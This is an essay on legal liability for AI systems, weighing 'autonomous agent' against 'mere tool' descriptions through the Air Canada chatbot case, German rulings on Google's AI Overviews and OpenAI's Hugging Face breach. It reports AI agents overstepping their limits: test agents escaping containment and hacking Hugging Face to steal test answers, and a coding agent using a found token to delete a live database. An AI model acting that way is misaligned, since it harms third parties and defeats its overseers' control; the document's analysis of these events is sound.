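# How the law can stop AI firms switching between "autonomous agent" and "mere tool"

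## The two descriptions and why they matter in law

An AI system can cause harm that no person decided on. For example, a chatbot might promise a customer a refund the company does not offer, or a coding program might delete a database that nobody asked it to touch. If the injured party sues, a court has to decide whose act it was. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an act, statement or output as belonging to a particular person or company. Firms that build or use AI describe their systems in two ways, and the choice can affect the court's decision. Under the *autonomy description*, the system acted independently of the firm. Under the *tool description*, the system is an instrument controlled by the firm or the user.

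In November, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, accused the AI industry of using whichever description suits it. He wrote that AI companies want output to count as human speech when the US First Amendment's protection against government restriction is at stake, and as the machine's own doing when somebody is looking for a person to blame. One of his examples is OpenAI's formal reply to a lawsuit by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself. The company argued that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech. In the same document, it argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had bypassed its guardrails.

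Schneier sees an earlier version of this in social media, whose owners called themselves publishers when they wanted editorial freedom and neutral carriers when they faced liability for a post. The distinction predates the internet. As Schneier (2026) explained in *AI and Liability*, a phone company transmits whatever callers say and does not answer for it, while a newspaper chooses its words and does. A chatbot's sentence fits neither category well, because no employee composes or approves it before it reaches the user. Schneier concludes that such text is a product and that the company behind the model should answer for it. But there is an argument for speech protection that does not depend on the companies' interests. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, warned that denying protection to AI output could in practice burden human speech online.

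The argument matters in practice in the United States because so much now depends on lawsuits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts say US law may not cover AI agents that go rogue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen suits against OpenAI alone. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several cases against AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of what is needed.

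### Four uses of two descriptions

Each description can help someone avoid blame or claim a right, so there are four combinations. All the examples below except Stephen Thaler's come from Schneier's list.

| | To avoid blame | To claim a right |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy description** | Air Canada disowned its chatbot's advice as the act of a separate legal entity | The inventor Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the author of a picture and claimed the copyright as its owner |
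| **Tool description** | OpenAI pleaded that a user had got round ChatGPT's guardrails | xAI told a court that its choices in building Grok are expressive acts and that Grok's output is protected speech |

The phrase "separate legal entity" in the Air Canada entry is a paraphrase. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, used it to describe what the airline was in effect suggesting.

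A firm that calls its system a tool accepts responsibility for it only if the firm is the one using it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that commentators who call generative AI "a tool" also say that the harm depends on the user. Used this way, the tool description shifts blame to the user as effectively as the autonomy description shifts it to the machine. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* quotes a similar defence of ChatGPT, which holds that the chatbot gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal.

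The "mere tool" defence is sometimes right. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and security, gave the examples of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate and a person who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. Blaming only the developer makes little sense in either case. But the same writer conceded that users may not fully understand the risks of a complex system, and the defence gets weaker the less they understand.

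### When two statements really conflict

Inconsistency comes in three strengths, and critics of the industry tend to run them together.

- **Contradiction in court.** One firm makes incompatible claims about the same system in legal proceedings.
- **Marketing against court papers.** A firm advertises one thing and pleads another. Tesla, for instance, has sold a driver-assistance package under the name Full Self-Driving and argued after crashes that the driver was responsible.
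- **Different firms, different positions.** Air Canada disowns a chatbot, and xAI claims Grok's output as its own expression.

A firm contradicts itself in the strict sense only when it gives conflicting descriptions in court. An advertisement may mislead buyers, and a claimant may be able to use it as evidence, but the firm never asked a judge to accept it. Different firms can also describe AI differently, and xAI has no duty to agree with an airline. The cases that follow are sorted by these three strengths of contradiction.

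They also shorten Schneier's list. He accuses "the industry", which never appears in court as a single party. Google comes closer. It spent two decades telling American courts that its search results were its own opinion, then answered a defamation suit over an AI Overview, the summary at the top of a results page, by saying that the system merely summarised the web. But those arguments were about two different products. OpenAI's answer does concern one system in one document, but nothing in Schneier's account of it describes ChatGPT as acting by itself. Blaming a user who got round the guardrails treats ChatGPT as a tool, and so does claiming its output as speech. The objection to that document has to be that OpenAI wants a speaker's protection without a speaker's responsibility. That is a serious complaint, but it is different from the complaint that a firm switches between "agent" and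 "tool".

"Autonomous" can describe how software runs or state a conclusion about who is responsible for it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses the word in the first sense in *AI and the Law* (2025), where an autonomous system completes objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Many current systems do this, and *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a real shift from a predictable tool to an actor whose behaviour people may no longer fully control. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) accept that AI agents act autonomously on a user's instructions but insist that they are fundamentally software. These two claims are compatible. A firm can also say without contradiction that its engineers shaped a system and that none of them chose a particular sentence. The problem arises when the firm concludes that nobody there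 is liable because nobody there chose the sentence.

### Who can be liable, and on what ground

The *developer* builds or trains the system, the *deployer* uses it in a business or service, and the *user* gives it instructions or relies on its output. Real incidents blur these roles. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in April. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Anthropic had developed the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, the maker of Cursor had built the coding agent on top of it, and PocketOS had set the agent to work. The three companies could each blame the other two. The Law Commission considers it currently unclear what duties each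 party in such a chain owes to the person harmed.

Most claims for accidental harm start with *negligence*. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed in it and so caused the harm. Proving *causation* means showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result of that conduct (*foreseeability*). An unconnected event between the conduct and the harm can break the chain of causation. A defendant who raises the *autonomy defence*, the argument that the AI system caused the harm by itself, is usually arguing either that the machine's unpredicted output broke the chain or that nobody could have foreseen that output.

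The Law Commission tests that argument on an imaginary household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers could say that the injury was unforeseeable, because they designed the robot to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. But English law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. It is enough to foresee that a robot sharing a floor with a child might hurt the child somehow, however small the chance. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues similarly that American courts should judge foreseeability at a high level of generality, since companies know that systems may pursue goals other than the ones people gave them and sell the systems anyway. Neither argument is enough to make the robot's makers liable. If they took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and the family would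 lose a negligence claim for that reason, not because the robot was autonomous.

*Product liability* avoids some of this. It makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Injured people sue after the harm occurs, but the prospect of being sued gives producers an indirect incentive to take care beforehand, as another Lawfare writer explains. Describing a system as autonomous helps a manufacturer less here, because "it did that by itself" may accurately describe the defect. Defendants have more to gain by arguing that there was no product, and Character.AI, a chatbot company, told a Florida court that it provides a service.

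Under *vicarious liability* one person, usually an employer, pays for a wrong committed by another, usually an employee. Lord Burrows set out two tests in the leading recent British statement of the law, *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). The relationship must be employment or something akin to it, and the wrong must be closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do. The supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an internal auditor put its payroll data online, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company and the second test was not met. Lawyers say that an employee who goes off on business of his own is on a "frolic".

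Scholars disagree about whether software can go on a frolic. If it can, the autonomy description has some legal force. The Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, says it cannot, because a program is an instrument like a typewriter or a fax machine, and its user bears the consequences of a malfunction even if nobody anticipated it. Lior is willing to treat the AI system as a subordinate but reaches the same conclusion, because the system exists only to carry out its makers' tasks and so has no business of its own to pursue. *Acting with AI* (2026), by contrast, places "autonomous drift" under both the frolic rule and strict product liability, so a deployer might escape a quasi-employer's liability while the manufacturer remained liable for a defect. DeMott's view fits existing doctrine best, since vicarious liability presupposes a wrongdoer who owed the victim a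 duty, and software owes no duties to anyone.

The word "agent" also causes confusion because it means different things in computer science and law. In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues goals with some independence. In law, *agency* is a relationship in which two persons, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. DeMott points out that both must be persons. A firm therefore does not appoint a legal agent by calling its product an agent. It would gain little if it did, because principals are commonly legally responsible for what their agents do within the agents' authority.

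The underlying concept is *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Companies have it, as do a river in New Zealand and some temples in India. The Law Commission notes that AI systems do not, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A claimant has to find a person or company to hold responsible instead, and in some cases there may be none. Legislators could fill such gaps by granting AI systems a form of personhood. The Commission lists filling these gaps as an argument for personhood, and the risk that developers would use their systems as "liability shields" as an argument against it.

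### Benefit and burden

The idea behind Schneier's charge has been in the California Civil Code since 1872. The code's *Section 3521* (2019) read "He who takes the benefit must bear the burden", and *Section 3521* (2024) now begins "A person who takes". Lord Burrows found much the same idea underlying vicarious liability: an employer who takes the benefit of someone's activities should bear the cost of the wrongs that person commits in the course of them. Applied to AI, this idea becomes the principle of *consistent attribution*, that whoever gets the credit for a system's benefits and rights should also answer for its harms.

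This is a persuasive reason for having a rule, but it is weak as a rule itself. Section 3509, which opens the California Civil Code's *Maxims Of Jurisprudence* (2009), provides that the maxims do not qualify the rest of the code and only help courts to apply it justly. Lord Burrows likewise kept the policy separate from the tests, treating it as at most a final check in difficult cases. The religious organisation in his case won, although the elder whose crime was at issue had been doing its work. DeMott describes an American case in which a commercial sponsor gave $8,000 to the operator of a website that published a defamatory message. The sponsor presumably expected some benefit from the money, but the judges all agreed that it was not liable for the operator's conduct because it had no right to control what he published.

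## Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI summaries: disowning what the system said

Air Canada owned the website on which its chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt in November 2022, whereas the sponsor in DeMott's example had no right to control the website that published the defamatory message. The dispute that followed has become the standard example of a company disowning its AI system. Moffatt claimed only C$880 before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and whose decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal member, Rivers, decided the case on the documents alone.

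### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the policy excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied within a week, and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

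Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and he had a screenshot of the chatbot's statement. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

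Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. His paraphrase of an unexplained assertion in a small claim is weak evidence that the airline had a theory of machine responsibility. The February email suggests that it had none, since its staff treated the chatbot as something the airline could correct. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

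Rivers rejected the defence in a few sentences, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat window.

### Why calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped

Even if Air Canada had argued the point properly and persuaded the tribunal that the chatbot was an agent in the legal sense, it would still have lost. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets out the relevant rules, and Canadian law is similar on these points.

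A principal is responsible first for what an agent has *actual authority* to do. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, so answering one about bereavement fares was part of its job. But the airline could reply that nobody had authorised the chatbot to misstate the policy.

That reply conflicts with the doctrine of *apparent authority*. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may speak for the principal. Air Canada had presented the chatbot on its own website as a source of information about its services. A company that privately limits what its agent may promise cannot use the limit against a customer who did not know about it.

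Air Canada's best argument was that Moffatt could have known the correct policy, because the chatbot's answer linked to it. Rivers considered this when deciding whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. The argument would have been stronger if the chat window had plainly warned customers that only the written policy counted.

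A principal is also liable when an agent with apparent authority makes a negligent misstatement to a customer, even if the principal was not itself careless. An employee at a ticket desk who carelessly gives wrong advice can be personally liable, but the employer remains liable too. So even if the chatbot had been "responsible for its own actions", Moffatt would have had a claim against Air Canada as well as the chatbot.

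If DeMott is right that software cannot be a legal agent, apparent authority applies to a chatbot only by analogy. But the chatbot's words would then be the airline's own, which makes the airline more directly liable.

Desai and Riedl are wary of the agent label for a different reason. They warn that treating software as a legal agent invites firms to limit their liability for it, for instance by arguing that it exceeded its authority or went on a frolic of its own. The usual answer, that agency law exists to bind principals, is convincing for statements to customers but less so when nobody relied on anything. If an AI agent gets into a stranger's database and deletes it, the stranger never formed a belief about what the agent was allowed to do, so apparent authority doesn't help, and the firm can say it never authorised the deletion. Desai and Riedl's warning is strongest in cases like this,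 though a statute such as California's AB 316, which bans the autonomy defence, can deal with them without settling whether software is an agent.

### Rules for "electronic agents"

Legislators settled much of this for contracts before chatbots became common. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message independently, without review by an individual. Such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew what they were doing at the time. The official comment to the Act describes the program as a tool of the person who uses it and makes that person responsible for the results. Acting independently is part of what makes a program an electronic agent under the Act, and it does not change who is bound, so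 a business can't avoid a contract on the ground that no employee reviewed the message.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took the same approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* of 2024. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under this rule, someone who talks a dealer's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar could not enforce the sale. Moffatt would have a much stronger case, because a 90-day window for refunds looks like an ordinary airline policy.

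A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and both instruments deal with contracts, while Moffatt sued in tort. They don't help someone defamed by an AI system, who usually has no contract with the company that runs it. That person must persuade a court that the words are the company's own, which Google has been disputing on two continents.

### Google's opinion and Google's summaries

For most of its history Google had good reason to claim its search results as its own. In 2002 Search King sued Google in a federal court in Oklahoma for lowering the rank of Search King's website. Google replied that its rankings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. The court agreed in 2003, reasoning that a judgement about a website's relative importance cannot be proved false. In 2012 Google commissioned a paper from the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk, who compared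 a search engine's choices to a newspaper editor's. A federal court in Florida accepted a similar argument in 2017, in *e-ventures Worldwide v. Google*.

Google has a reason to say the opposite about its AI Overviews. Late in 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the customers had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Executives found the claim at the top of Google's results, in text generated by its Gemini model, and the search box suggested phrases about a settlement when they typed the company's name. They tried Google's correction tools without success, and in March 2025 the company sued for defamation in a Minnesota state court. The suit was one of at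 least six over AI defamation in the United States in two years, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

Google's answer was that AI Overviews summarise the web. No judge has yet decided whether that is a defence, because the parties have spent much of their time arguing over which court should hear the case. Google wanted a federal court, which large companies usually prefer. Google could tell that the case qualified for federal court from a letter in which Wolf River claimed more than $24 million, but it missed the deadline for moving the case there, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). In January a federal judge sent the case back to the state court. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Wolf River's economic losses make its case considerably stronger.

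In a similar case, Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that a Delaware judge had allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to proceed, while postponing the novel questions. One of them is Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot itself, so he is relying on its output as evidence about Google while suing over output about himself that he says is false.

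Google's two positions were consistent as long as it showed only links and extracts. The opinion defence requires the speech to be Google's, while the summary defence works best if the speech is somebody else's, especially in the United States, where Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's content. Google can reply that a search engine may claim its ranking as its own speech without claiming the pages it ranks, just as the editor of an anthology can claim the selection as her own work without claiming to have written the poems.

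The reply fails when an overview makes a claim that none of its sources made. If no website reported that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, Google is the only possible author of that claim. The opinion defence would not help Google much either, because whether a state has sued a company is a fact that a court can check.

### The Munich ruling

In May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, examined an AI Overview in this way and granted most of the injunction sought by a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When somebody typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January, a search with the suggested word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Under separate headings, it listed the features of the supposed scam and gave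 advice on what to do about it. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers resubmitted theirs through its online form. A search eight days later still produced similar text.

Under German law, a search engine that only makes other people's pages findable has to act once somebody alerts it to an obvious violation, but a company that makes a statement itself, or adopts someone else's as its own, is directly responsible for it. A claimant seeking an injunction against such a company does not have to prove fault. Google argued that it was merely a search engine automatically displaying other people's information, and that sensible users could see this from the links. At the hearing, its lawyers added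 that users know they should not blindly trust AI-generated information. Google also defended the content by citing customers' online complaints about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands.

LG München I rejected all of these arguments. The overview had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including a connection between the publishers and companies they had nothing to do with. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to the public, and was the only party with influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting anybody. The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation, so if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, victims of less obvious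 ones would have no remedy against anyone.

The court used a rule from press law to reject the argument about sceptical users. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everybody knew they were unreliable and had to check every link. This part of the judgment comes closest to consistent attribution, because Google was relying on the convenience of a ready answer while arguing that readers should not trust that answer without checking it.

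Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment on an Oxford law blog, called the falsehood ordinary and the liability theory unusual. The theory has limits, though. The publishers asked for an injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and not for damages, for which German law normally requires fault. The court did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained twice. The publishers also lost on two of the statements they challenged. The court did not consider one of them, that they worked with a particular debt collector, damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The other appeared in neither overview.

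The court held Google responsible as the author of the headline accusation but gave it only part of an author's protection, which should trouble anyone who wants attribution to be consistent. The accusation counted as an opinion, and German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions. The court accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. Security Management, a trade magazine, overstated the ruling when it reported that AI statements have no free speech protection. The reduced weight probably did not decide the case, because the opinion rested on a false factual claim, the supposed link to the other companies, and that would have weakened a human author's defence too. But if other courts also give AI opinions less weight, AI companies will be able to complain,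 with some justice, that judges switch descriptions too.

Google announced it would appeal. Its spokesperson said AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", and noted that the decision was not final. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court reached a different conclusion about the same feature. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company asked the court to stop Google's AI from naming its brands in lists of cheaper imitations. The company argued that Google controlled the algorithms and presented the text as part of its own service. The court dismissed the application. It held that an ordinary user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google does not steer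 the text's content, which depends solely on which published information fits the query according to the patterns the AI recognises.

The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues, plausibly, that the two rulings do not necessarily conflict. The perfume texts largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the text about the publishers included invented claims. The legal tests also differed. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume.

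It does not reconcile what the two courts wrote about control. The Munich court found that Google was the only party able to influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that it had no decisive influence on the content. Each is accurate about one kind of control, since Google designs the system but does not choose the individual answer. A court has to decide which kind matters. The Berlin judges noted that trademark law is directed at a defendant who can end the use, and Google can surely filter or switch off an overview. Their point about commercial communication supports the result better than their point about control does.

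In both courts, Google at least argued consistently that the content came from other people's websites, and it did not blame the AI for acting on its own. This defence is better than the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada because it is true of many overviews, but it fails when the system has made something up.

Courts elsewhere in Germany have mostly moved towards the Munich view. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court had already accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*), but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary turned out not to be false. This September a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which users put questions directly to the AI. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, in which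 AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. He wrote to Google on the day he found out, but Google told him it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not change that. The Aachen judges held Google responsible because it provides the AI search, knew of the complaint and could easily have checked it. They wrote that Google would have found out the statements were false if it had just put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

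## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion: harm that no person chose

The publishers who sued Google in Munich did not have to prove that anyone at Google meant to call their shop a scam. Hacking victims often have to prove more, because computer-intrusion laws usually apply only to people who acted intentionally or knowingly. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers, and OpenAI says no human told the models to do it.

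Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the whole attack and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring how well they could exploit software vulnerabilities, and they had searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

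In the test, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, meaning copies of its models working on separate tasks, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports these figures from the testimony of Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident.

### Did OpenAI blame its models?

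Some news organisations reported that an OpenAI model had gone rogue. Deutsche Welle ran Fatimah's (2026) story under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and NPR's headline also used the word "rogue". OpenAI (2026) did not use that word in its statement. It wrote that a combination of its models had driven the incident, and that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could test them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." The Axios headline *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was closer to OpenAI's wording, although OpenAI had mentioned more than one model.

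Parts of the statement were still favorable to OpenAI. Its title presented OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing an incident, when OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's servers. The statement also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards is a human decision, so talk of an AI agent acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company. He is right about the safeguards. He also said that the system had followed specific instructions in its prompt, but as far as anyone knows, the prompt did not mention attacking another company. Shea-Blymyer thought the models had done the hack by themselves. The two accounts are compatible because the models selected the target under test conditions that people had set.

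OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which clearly describes them as autonomous. It also said that the incident "should never have occurred", and admitted that it had left out some of its usual safeguards and should have reacted earlier to warning signs. OpenAI therefore attributed the break-in to the models and also accepted responsibility for failing to prevent it.

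Schneier's charge does not fit this incident well. OpenAI did not offer the models' autonomy as an excuse, and it has not called them a mere tool in order to claim a right. The closest it came to contradicting itself was in its answer to the parents of the sixteen-year-old, which treated ChatGPT as a tool. That was a different case about a different product, although one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already gone on sale. A critic could fairly add that the statement that "no human directed" the intrusion, even if accurate and candid, could also help OpenAI in a legal defence.

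### A lawsuit without the victim

That defence may get its first test in California. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that nobody seems to have publicly sued an AI developer before over damage done by systems that went rogue.

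Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has not joined the case. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration in July. LASST therefore had to base its case on an injury of its own. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explain the break-in to regulators, civil society groups and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverted staff time can count as an injury, in a case the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna.

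LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The main part would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. That wording would leave the central difficulty unresolved. If OpenAI's agents later broke into another company's computers and no one at OpenAI knew, OpenAI could argue that it had not knowingly accessed them and so had not breached the order.

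OpenAI's spokesperson called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case.

### The missing state of mind

LASST mainly alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. LASST therefore has to show that somebody acted knowingly. The main federal hacking law has similar requirements.

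According to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents themselves accessed Hugging Face "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". It also quotes an agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", though OpenAI says that agent declined to take part. But a program is not a person, so its written reasoning does not count as anyone's knowledge unless a legal rule attributes it to someone.

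LASST also uses both descriptions. It treats the agents as knowing actors when the statute requires knowledge, and as OpenAI's instruments when someone must be held responsible for their actions. So switching can help claimants as well as defendants.

California's ban on the autonomy defence, which LASST cites, stops OpenAI from using that defence, but LASST must still prove that someone knew about the break-in. As a fallback, LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and that this is itself an unfair business practice. That claim does not obviously require such proof.

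### Fault in how OpenAI ran the test

A claimant can avoid the question of who knew about the break-in by suing over the way OpenAI designed and supervised the test. This would be an ordinary negligence claim, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence for it:

- OpenAI ran the test without the protections it applies to its public products. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the standard ChatGPT set-up.
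- It had systems for monitoring what models write in their reasoning, but did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.
- An internal team noticed in late May that agents were getting on to the internet when they should not have been.
- In early July, OpenAI dealt with a security incident involving the same agents' activity and then restarted the tests. The break-in followed within days.

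OpenAI could foresee the general kind of harm, and that is enough, as with the Law Commission's household robot. A company that asks models to hack, and makes them less likely to refuse, can foresee that they might hack something it did not intend. After May, OpenAI also had evidence that the models were getting out. Its best reply is that it had tested and validated the isolated environment, and that the models escaped through flaws nobody had known about, but it did not need to foresee those particular flaws.

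OpenAI has a stronger argument on breach. Its estimates about monitoring, made in hindsight, show that a precaution would have worked, but a court would have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have taken it beforehand. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. This argument is weaker because failing to pass on a warning can itself be negligent.

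Even a convincing negligence case would not satisfy section 502, which requires knowledge. The negligence claim would in any case belong to Hugging Face, which has shown no sign of bringing one. Wilful blindness, which usually means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it, comes closer to satisfying section 502. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. But OpenAI could have known that agents were misbehaving inside its own network without suspecting that they would enter Hugging Face's.

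### Judging AI by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for a state of mind that AI programs lack. A law that requires intention might give immunity to anyone who uses a program that has none. They propose two solutions, both borrowed from existing law.

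Ayres and Balkin's first solution is to ascribe intentions to AI programs. In the law of intentional torts, a person who knows that an injury is substantially certain to follow from an act is treated as intending it. Courts would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Their other solution is an objective standard, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Where a law makes a human being liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, the people who design, maintain and implement an AI program would instead have to act reasonably.

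Under this approach, OpenAI's liability for the Hugging Face intrusion would depend on whether it took reasonable care to keep its agents out of other people's computers, rather than on whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. The evidence for negligence would then also support a hacking claim.

Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that the law considers what a defendant was thinking in order to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a person could be convicted of making online threats only if he understood that others might find them threatening, because a stricter rule would scare people away from lawful speech. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which can't be scared away from anything. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. This second argument fits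 the case well, because if 700 contractors had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, a court could easily find people who knew what they were doing.

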